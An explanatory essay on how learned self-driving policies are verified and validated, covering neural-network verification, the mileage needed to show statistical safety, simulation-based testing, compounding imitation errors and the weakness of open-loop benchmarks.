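Reachability analysis deals with the control loop directly. It starts with a set of possible initial states and uses the network and the vehicle's physics to calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for all the steps calculated.

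The sets are usually too large, and the excess grows with each step. Suppose a car is up to one metre to either side of the lane centre, and a learned controller halves the offset at each step. After one step the car is within half a metre of the centre. A crude calculation bounds the position (±1 metre) and the correction (±0.5 metres) separately and adds them to get ±1.5 metres. This range is too wide because it includes the case where a car on the far right steers further right, which the controller never does. The range then becomes the starting set for the next step. After five steps the calculated range is ±7.6 metres, while the car is actually within about three centimetres of the centre.

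This is the same error as with interval bounds in the small network, where the calculation treats two dependent quantities as independent. Better tools use geometric shapes that preserve many of these dependencies. But they still enclose a complicated set in a simpler shape, and any excess carries over into the next step. Engineers can reduce the excess by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces, though this requires more computation.

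They can also avoid stepping through time by finding a certificate. One type, a Lyapunov function, works like height in a valley. If the controller moves the system downhill from every point in a region, the system can't climb out, so the software has to check only one step from each point. In the 2025 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 80 queries of this kind about a simplified drone, proving 68 of them. But the network had only 275 parameters, and the benchmark's designers had replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates it, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

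*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes certificates as the most scalable of these techniques and the most specific. It places reachability in the middle and methods that divide the whole environment into discrete states at the other end, as the most formal and least scalable. Closed-loop problems have their own contest, ARCH-COMP. Sasaki et al. describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP, whose queries concern only a network's outputs.

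### Nobody can write down a pedestrian

The requirements for ACAS Xu were easy to state because each input is a physical quantity, so "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. A comparable requirement for a driving policy would begin "for every camera image that contains a pedestrian", and a pedestrian is no easier to define in pixels than a school bus's stop arm. The pedestrian may be a child, or half hidden by a pushchair, or dark against a dark wall. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) describe this difficulty in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*: "we do not have specifications for the ML modules".

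The usual substitute is a small neighbourhood around one photograph. Each pixel may become slightly brighter or darker, often by no more than 1/255 of the full range, and the network's answer must stay the same. Software can work with this definition, but the proof covers only changes to that one photograph that are too small for a person to notice. Simply widening the neighbourhood doesn't help. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a neighbourhood large enough to include the same scene at night also includes images that no camera could produce.

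Researchers working on TaxiNet, a neural network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, replaced the camera with a second network that generates images. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and feeds its images straight into the controller. The combined network maps these four numbers to a steering command, so engineers can again write requirements about position and heading.

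VNN-COMP includes a version of this with 203,000 parameters. Its queries check whether the combined network always stays within a stated margin of a set of much simpler linear formulas. In 2025 six tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but a real image of a taxiway with fresh rubber marks or another aircraft's shadow is covered only if the generator can produce the same image. The gap between generated and real images still has to be assessed by testing.

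A benchmark closer to driving joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. Three tools settled all 21 queries, 12 of which had counterexamples, meaning that the estimate could fall outside the allowed range. A counterexample may be due to the generator drawing the vehicle at the wrong distance.

Ghalan and colleagues applied verification to end-to-end steering itself. In the CARLA driving simulator, they trained small networks to steer a car at a constant 20 miles per hour on a highway and on an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and another from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. They then captured pairs of images from identical camera positions, one clear and one with, for example, fog, and defined

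image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

This reduces thousands of varying pixels to one number, the fog strength s. The verifier divides the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds the steering in each. The researchers had first tried a standard physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulated fog, which shows that a fog model can look right to people and still give the wrong set of images for testing the network.

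To pass, a network had to keep its average steering error along the route below a limit. The limit was the error that, if held for 1.85 seconds, would move the car the 67 centimetres to the edge of its lane. The researchers had chosen 1.85 seconds to fit their highway drives and kept it for the arterial. They also ran every case in the simulator. Excluding clear conditions, where the calculation is trivial, the simulation and the calculation agreed in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, the network failed the calculation but the car stayed in its lane in the simulator. The verifier allows the strength of the fog or darkness to vary independently at each of 133 positions along the road, and some of the resulting patterns push the steering error past the limit but would not occur in reality.

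The network trained only in clear conditions gave the most interesting result, on the arterial in fog. Its calculated average steering error was 69% of the limit in full fog but 101% at s = 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. That may be so, but the result at 0.41 doesn't explain why the car left its lane on every lap in full fog, where the calculated error was acceptable. The average over the whole route may hide a stretch with large errors. The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and a 41% blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like thin fog.

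The study shows that software can check a camera-based steering network against every strength of a defined disturbance in a few minutes per case. The study includes no pedestrians, and it leaves out rain because the simulator generates rain partly at random.

Miao and colleagues describe a way to keep the proof away from pixels altogether. Their perception module reports quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. A "perception contract" states how wrong those reports may be in each situation, and engineers prove that the controller stays safe as long as the errors remain within those limits. Whether the real module respects the limits is something they can check only on data. The team tried a correction method based on such contracts in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in safety violations. It prevented the violation in 33, and they suggest that in the rest the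 contract didn't match the module's actual errors. The approach also needs a controller that acts only on the reported quantities, which a pure end-to-end policy doesn't have. (Other engineers prove properties of a separate guard that can override the policy.)

### How large a network the tools can handle

Organisers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, in Lisbon, which again compared tools for scalability and speed. The 2025 results give an idea of the range:

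| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Queries the best tool settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TaxiNet with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet16 has far more parameters than the ACAS Xu networks, but verifying properties of it is a smaller advance than that difference suggests. The VGGNet16 queries concern altered pixels in particular photographs, in some cases a single pixel, while the ACAS Xu queries cover whole regions of airspace. When the input can change only slightly, most units can't switch on or off, so the software has few separate cases to check.

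The transformers are more relevant to current driving research, much of which uses that type of network, as Guan and colleagues show. The benchmark's designers limited these transformers to two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier. They also removed the easiest queries, so the tools are somewhat better than the score suggests. But the networks being verified label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

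PilotNet, with about 250,000 parameters, is not much larger than the TaxiNet benchmark. The largest network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has 101,888 ReLUs, close to the roughly 107,000 in the PilotNet-style network they used to train it. Ten years after PilotNet, researchers have verified steering networks of roughly its size. The seven-billion-parameter model in *Alpamayo-R1* is about 50 times the size of VGGNet16 and 90,000 times the size of the larger vision transformer. The software in today's robotaxis is harder to compare. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when too few technical details were available.

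*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* calls for methods that are more scalable and more expressive. Scalability has improved a great deal, as the ACAS Xu times show. Expressiveness, the range of requirements that engineers can state, is the harder problem for driving, because even a fast verifier can't check a requirement about pedestrians until someone has formally defined what a pedestrian is.

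### Checking a policy from the outside

Most of these tools also need the network's weights, which a regulator may not have. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only recordings of what a robot does. A regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time, such as staying below a speed limit throughout a run. For each run, software computes a margin, which is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it. The regulator looks at the total, the worst run and the average violation.

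The team tried this on a policy that plays the racing game *Mario Kart*, using 100 runs, and on a small wheeled robot. After they adjusted the rewards and retrained the policies, compliance with six rules rose by 43.8% on average. The worst violation became less severe for only three of the six rules, and the severity of the worst violation matters more for safety than average compliance.

Sakano and colleagues call this verification, and their rules are as precise as any in this field. But the method checks only recorded runs, and the researchers state that it doesn't address coverage or rare events. If a policy breaks a rule once in 10,000 runs, a regulator who watches 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing a violation.

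## How much driving would show that a policy is safe enough?

The regulator would need to watch about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that happens once in 10,000 runs. The same calculation gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death before its record is good evidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

### The distance without a death

Suppose a policy causes λ deaths per mile and the risk is the same in every mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − λ. The chance of driving n such miles in a row is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). A clean record is convincing if a dangerous policy would rarely produce one. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, then

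e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The current death rate gives almost the same result. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02, while *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the non-profit National Safety Council,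 gives 1.12. A fleet has to drive further to show that it matches safer human drivers, so the distance would be 294 million miles at the first rate and 267 million at the second.

The death rate varies more by state than by year. NHTSA's 2025 estimates are 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles for Massachusetts and 1.50 for Arizona, so a fleet would need to drive about 526 million miles without a death to show that it matches drivers in Massachusetts, but only 200 million in Arizona. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. For example, a fleet that drives only in easy conditions will look good against an average that includes hard ones.

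A 95% confidence level means that a policy with exactly the human death rate would produce such a clean record only one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the policy has a 95% chance of being safe.

A shorter record without a death is easier to get by luck. Over 200 million miles, a driver with the 2013 human death rate would cause 2.18 deaths on average, and the chance of causing none is e^(−2.18), or about 11%. A record of 200 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than a third higher than the human rate.

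A policy that is safer than human drivers can also fail this test. A policy with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with half the human rate has a 22% chance. A single death doesn't prove that the policy is worse than human drivers, but it raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

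### Measuring the rate takes longer

Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far a fleet must drive if deaths do occur. Their results, all at 95% confidence, are:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate in 2013, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
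| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last two rows are long because counts of rare events vary by chance. The typical variation is about the square root of the count, so a fleet with four deaths could easily have had two or six. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

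To show that a policy is safer than human drivers, a test must distinguish two similar death counts. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a policy that was 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance typically shifts the count by about 10, so the gap of 25 is just large enough for the test to detect the improvement 80% of the time. With 5 billion miles, the test would detect it only half the time. If the policy were only 5% safer, the fleet would need to drive 215 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

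A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. A policy with half the human death rate would need a little over a billion miles by the same formula, although the formula is rough when the expected number of deaths is so small. Regulators could also accept weaker evidence. Kalra and Paddock mention a test that shows only that a policy is not worse than people by more than some small margin. If the margin were 20% and the policy were actually 20% safer, 2.8 billion miles would be enough.

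Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance needed to show that a policy is safe enough is about 70 times shorter when counting injuries. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. He estimated from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

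This is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it assumes that a learned policy has the same mix of minor and serious crashes as human drivers, who have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A policy might almost never scrape a parked car but still, on rare occasions, fail to brake at all for a pedestrian, which would give it a low crash rate and a high death rate.

The injury and crash figures for human drivers are also less reliable. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true crash rate is 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. If a fleet had 300 crashes per 100 million miles and recorded all of them, its crash rate would be 58% higher than the reported human rate but 21% lower than the estimated one.

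Even a precise average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. For example, a fleet could reduce total deaths by saving many passengers' lives, yet kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman lists such risk transfer among the things that matter for public acceptance.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers debated this question for aircraft software long before they did for robotaxis. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the usual requirement for civil airliners, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement excluded software faults, which they considered unreasonable. It is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

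Testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is far too few to estimate a rate.

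Engineers can also extrapolate with a "reliability growth model", which projects how the failure rate will fall as programmers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. The model predicted that the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

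Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on because the faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first and are fixed first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who extrapolates from a falling rate of human takeovers in a supervised car relies on a similar trend.

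Both papers discuss conventional software, but Butler and Finelli's calculation of test time treats the program as a black box, so it applies equally to a trained policy. At 25 miles per hour, the 2013 human death rate comes to about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, so showing that a policy matches human drivers would take about 1/270 of the test time needed for the airliner requirement. Fleets can also be large. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo now reports more than 200 million miles with no human driver. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour could cover 11 billion miles in just over five years.

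### The policy changes before the miles add up

Those five years would provide evidence about a single λ only if the policy stayed the same throughout. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. The comparison is partly right, because if the cars really are safer, people die while regulators wait for better statistics. But unlike a drug, which normally stays the same throughout a trial, driving software changes while the cars accumulate miles.

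Suppose a fleet drives five million miles a week and gets a new policy every four weeks, so each version drives 20 million miles. At the human death rate, a version would have an 80% chance of causing no deaths, so its record would be very little evidence of its true death rate. Injuries are more informative. At the human rate there would be about 15 per version, and if a bad update doubled that to 30, the company would almost certainly notice. If the fleet already had 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, there would be about three per version. A doubling to six would be much harder to recognise, because a version that was no worse would still have six or more about 9% of the time.

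The company will want to add up the miles driven by all versions of its policy. Littlewood and Strigini describe the risk of doing this when the versions differ only by ordinary bug fixes. Their models mostly assumed that a fix works, but a bad fix can add a new fault, and they call the possible increase in unreliability "unbounded". The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. The problem is worse for a trained policy because retraining can change every parameter.

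Koopman writes that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, such as a new city, "potentially invalidates previous experience". In 2025 there was speculation that Waymo might move to a fully end-to-end system despite its stated objections. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* quotes Koopman as calling a car redesigned that way "a completely different vehicle" and saying that anyone who said the old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim".

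Developers can reply that some of the old version's driving record still counts, because the sensors, brakes and much of the training data stay the same and a retrained policy will usually handle most situations as the old one did. Littlewood and Strigini also keep the earlier evidence after a fix and combine it with the failure-free running that follows. If a developer can show that an update changed behaviour only in certain situations, it can retest those and keep the old record for the rest.

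How much this helps depends on how much earlier miles still count after each update. As a rough illustration, suppose a regulator discounts all earlier miles by a fixed percentage whenever the policy changes. If those miles keep half their value at each update, the fleet above can never accumulate more than the equivalent of 40 million miles. If they keep 90%, the limit is 200 million. To reach 275 million, they would have to keep about 93%.

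A developer with a modular system could defend a figure like that for a small change to one module. With a pure end-to-end policy, the developer would have to rely on the library of test scenes, which covers common situations much better than rare ones. The old evidence is therefore likely to be least applicable to the changed policy in the rare situations that cause most of the uncertainty about deaths.

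### Simulating the rare events

Simulation avoids part of this problem, because a developer can run the whole set of tests again on every new version. It also makes it easy to accumulate miles. Waymo says its automated critic checks for bad driving on real roads and in tens of billions of simulated miles, which is more than the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so developers can save effort by simulating dangerous moments more often than they occur on the road. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the policy crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. These crashes happen once per 100 million miles, so a developer simulating ordinary traffic would need 9.6 billion miles to see 96 of them and estimate their rate to within 20%. A developer who simulates only the cut-ins needs 96,000 short runs,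 and can then multiply the share of runs that end in a crash by the number of cut-ins per real mile to get the rate of these crashes per mile.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to continuous traffic. If a nearby driver brakes sharply in one of every 1,000 encounters, the simulator might raise that to one in ten and count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash. This weighting cancels out the exaggeration, so the estimated crash rate is still correct on average. Choosing what to exaggerate is difficult because a crash often depends on several drivers' actions over many seconds.

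In their 2023 paper *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to make that choice. The networks controlled the surrounding cars and learned when a hostile manoeuvre would be most informative. Because networks learn almost nothing from uneventful moments, the researchers removed those from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car among simulated traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain held for fatal crashes, 11 billion miles would shrink to between 110,000 and 11 million.

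The speed-up reduces chance variation in the estimate but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. In the cut-in example, if the real frequency is twice what the developer assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, no matter how many simulations the developer runs. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software, where test inputs must statistically match those in actual use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

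The simulated cars and pedestrians also have to react to the policy as real ones would, and the network has to respond to simulated sensor data as it would to real data. Looking realistic to a person isn't enough, as Ghalan and colleagues found with the standard fog formula.

Hazards missing from the simulator are harder to deal with, because they add nothing to the estimated crash rate. One that killed someone every 100 million miles would roughly double the death rate of a policy that otherwise matched human drivers, without changing the simulated result. Waymo acknowledges that driving without a human reveals new situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". It has a commercial reason to stress this, since it has more driverless miles than its rivals, but the problem also affects its own simulator.

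Developers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with what happens on the road. A large fleet collects enough data to check predictions of hard braking, near misses and minor crashes within weeks or months. Checking a predicted death rate requires data on dozens of deaths, which takes billions of miles of real driving to collect. Until a fleet has driven that far, relying on a simulated death rate means assuming that a simulator that predicts common events accurately also predicts fatal crashes accurately.

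## Why do policies that test well fail in use?

Developers can't wait for billions of miles of driving before choosing between two policies, so they compare them on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test scenes with a fixed scoring rule. A popular one, NAVSIM, feeds a policy recorded sensor data and takes its plan for the next four seconds. Software then checks the plan against the recorded traffic for collisions, driving off the road, slow progress and discomfort. The standard test has 12,146 scenes, according to *SV-WAM* (2026). *OSWAM* (2026) reports that human drivers score 90.3 out of 100 on this test and presents a learned planner with the same score.

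Scores like these suggest that learned planners drive about as well as people. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners closed-loop in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes from recordings and renders new camera images as the car moves. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route.

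| Policy | Trained in closed loop? | NAVSIM score | Scenes with a zero score, out of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model | No | 89.2 | 299 |
| WA-JEPA, which predicts how the scene will develop | No | 91.7 | 245 |
| DrivoR, which scores candidate paths | No | 90.1 | 217 |
| py123d_garage, from the organisers of an AlpaSim contest | Yes | 88.6 | 63 |
| Lao Siji, the team's own policy | Yes | 88.7 | 35 |

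WA-JEPA scores higher than the human drivers on NAVSIM but gets zero on 57% of the closed-loop scenes. Unfamiliarity explains part of the gap, since Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained on other scenes from the same collection and the other three policies hadn't. Lao Siji's result is also somewhat inflated because the team used these 433 scenes to choose its design, though an earlier version came third on the contest's hidden test. Even so, no one could have predicted from a NAVSIM score of 91.7 that a policy would fail this often.

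### How small errors build up

A network that learns only from careful driving drifts off the road, so PilotNet's engineers added shifted camera views to its training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, on how bad such drift can get.

Suppose that, in situations the expert encounters, a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε, and that it drives for T steps. In the worst case, its first mistake puts the car somewhere the expert never went, and it gets every later step wrong as well. It has T chances to make that first mistake, and each could lead to as many as T wrong steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

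T × ε × T = T²ε

At ten decisions per second, a policy takes 100 steps in ten seconds. With an error rate of 0.1%, the limit over that time is 10 mistakes. In the worst case just described, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.9. Over 20 seconds the limit rises to 40. A policy that got back on track immediately after each mistake would average Tε mistakes, or 0.1 in the first ten seconds.

Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), to get close to that lower figure. Engineers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one. They add the answers to the training data, retrain on everything and repeat. The extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

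uTε

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same error rate of 0.1%, the main term is 0.1.

Comparing 10 with 0.1 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because a policy may well make more errors in the odd situations it reaches than on the expert's route. Also, u isn't always small. An expert can easily correct a car that is 20 centimetres off centre, but not one that has already run a red light into cross traffic.

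Letting a half-trained policy drive on real roads is dangerous, so Gao and colleagues used the AlpaSim simulator, with a teacher program in place of the human expert. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose standard model cannot turn at intersections. After further training on human recordings alone, it scored zero on 91 of the 433 scenes, including 56 where it left the road or its route. The team then let successive versions drive in the simulator. From many of the positions they reached, the teacher program used the map to calculate a path back to the route. After five rounds, the number of scenes with a zero score fell to 35, and the number where the policy left the road or its route fell to 16. Front collisions stayed at 15, as expected, since the teacher program corrected the steering but never reduced the speed.

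When the team left out the steering corrections, the policy's performance fell almost to its earlier level. This is good evidence that compounding error caused most of those departures. The repair also took little computing, about 36 hours on a single graphics card.

The quadratic bound was long a standard argument against pure imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can overstate how far an imitator falls short of the expert. They studied policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. With this loss and a fixed number of recordings, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward for a run has a fixed maximum regardless of its length, the shortfall need not grow at all. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators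 did no worse relative to the expert on longer runs.

The linear result assumes that the policy uses the same network at every step, that this network can match the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Driving policies generally meet the first condition, but human drivers don't meet the last, since the same driver may take a gap in traffic one day and wait the next. Foster and colleagues prove that with such an expert, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

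Steering adds another difficulty because it is continuous, so a network never matches the expert's steering angle exactly and the outcome depends on whether small errors grow or shrink. If each step enlarges an offset by 10%, one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even if the system itself damps disturbances and the expert acts smoothly. Recordings of an expert who stays on course don't show how the expert would correct a deviation, so a policy can fit them almost perfectly and still steer the wrong way after a small one. The result doesn't hold if the recordings cover a wide enough spread of positions, which PilotNet's shifted views were a way of providing.

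### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also copy the expert's actions using the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the driver's braking very accurately from that light, without using the part of the image that shows the pedestrian the driver is braking for. Once the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network may never start braking. The car would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though the network would have less information.

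Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, described the inertia problem, a version of this failure that can occur without a dashboard light. Most stops last a while, so a car that is stationary in a recording is usually still stationary a moment later. A network can therefore learn that low speed predicts no acceleration, and after stopping correctly at a red light, it may fail to set off again. Gao and colleagues saw a similar symptom in openpilot's standard model, whose planned speed falls towards zero in closed loop. On HUGSIM, another simulator built from real scenes, the model completed only 22% of its route on average. They don't establish the cause, and the model also has no route input.

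*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a more systematic test for misleading cues, built in the driving simulator CARLA. It contains 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that CARLA's usual scenarios don't include, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Each model's result, on a scale of 0 to 100, combines the share of routes the car completes without any infraction with a driving score that reflects how far it gets and penalizes infractions.

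PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain its failures. It scored 100 at roadworks marked with cones. When the researchers removed the cones and left only the large construction warning sign in the road, it scored 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, not for whatever was blocking the lane. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, probably because a cone often stands in that position. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, relied on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed.

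One of the extreme changes was a wall blocking the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The score of every model the researchers analysed closely fell from around 100 to 0. TransFuser++ has a laser scanner, which measures distance directly, so the picture should not have misled it, but it drove into the wall too.

The models performed much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, with an average drop of 7.2%. They had therefore learned more than a list of CARLA's objects. But when they needed an unusual response, such as waiting behind a completely blocked road, they tended to keep driving along the lane.

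### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training data determine what a policy should do in familiar situations but are consistent with many different behaviours in new ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of networks on the same data, changing only details such as the random starting values. Networks within a group scored almost the same on ordinary tests but differed much more on stress tests, such as recognising distorted images.

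A policy that had learned to stop for the children near a school bus could have the same test score as one that had correctly learned to stop for the bus's stop arm. Gerstenecker and colleagues report a real example, in which TransFuser++ and SimLingo, a vision-language model, have combined scores of 80.8 and 80.9 on ordinary CARLA routes. On the altered routes, TransFuser++ scores 67.5 and SimLingo 62.2, and they have different weaknesses. With snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's stop infractions rise from 6% to 33% of scenarios because it halts too far from the line, while TransFuser++ is unaffected. Removing the warning sign from the roadworks reduces SimLingo's score by only a quarter, from 76 to 56. The two models have different sensors and designs, so they illustrate the problem less well than networks that differ only in their starting values.

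Gao and colleagues trained three copies of Lao Siji that differed only in that way. The copies had similar average scores of 0.902, 0.908 and 0.912 out of 1, but they may still fail in different scenes, and the averages are weak evidence of how they would behave in conditions outside the 433 scenes. A developer that releases the highest-scoring copy is choosing among policies whose differences it has mostly not measured.

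### What the benchmarks miss

Open-loop tests make such problems hard to notice, because a policy can do well on them while barely using the scene. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a small network received only the car's speed and acceleration, with no camera images. The network still matched the best planners on nuScenes, a standard set of recorded drives.

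A policy can have a low average error in testing and still fail dangerously. Suppose the test compares the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. In 99 of 100 recordings the driver keeps a steady speed, and in the other the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared for someone in the road. A policy that assumes constant speed is right 99 times, but in the other case it overshoots by 18 metres and would hit the person. Its average error is still only 18 centimetres.

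Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results to see how well open-loop tests predict driving on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. Among seven planners, UniAD stayed closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.73 metres, but had the second-worst driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 means that smaller errors always go with better scores, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

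NAVSIM's checks predict Bench2Drive scores better. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.90, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the planners in the same order. But SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2, which have nearly equal NAVSIM scores of 91.6 and 92.0, score 67 and 89 on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to SafeDrive's caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of the scoring they used for this comparison counts slow driving separately. The eight planners also vary widely in quality, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between the best ones.

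A policy can also get a high closed-loop score while committing infractions on many routes. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route therefore scores 50. SparseDriveV2 had the highest score in the comparison, 89, but completed only 70% of the routes without an infraction.

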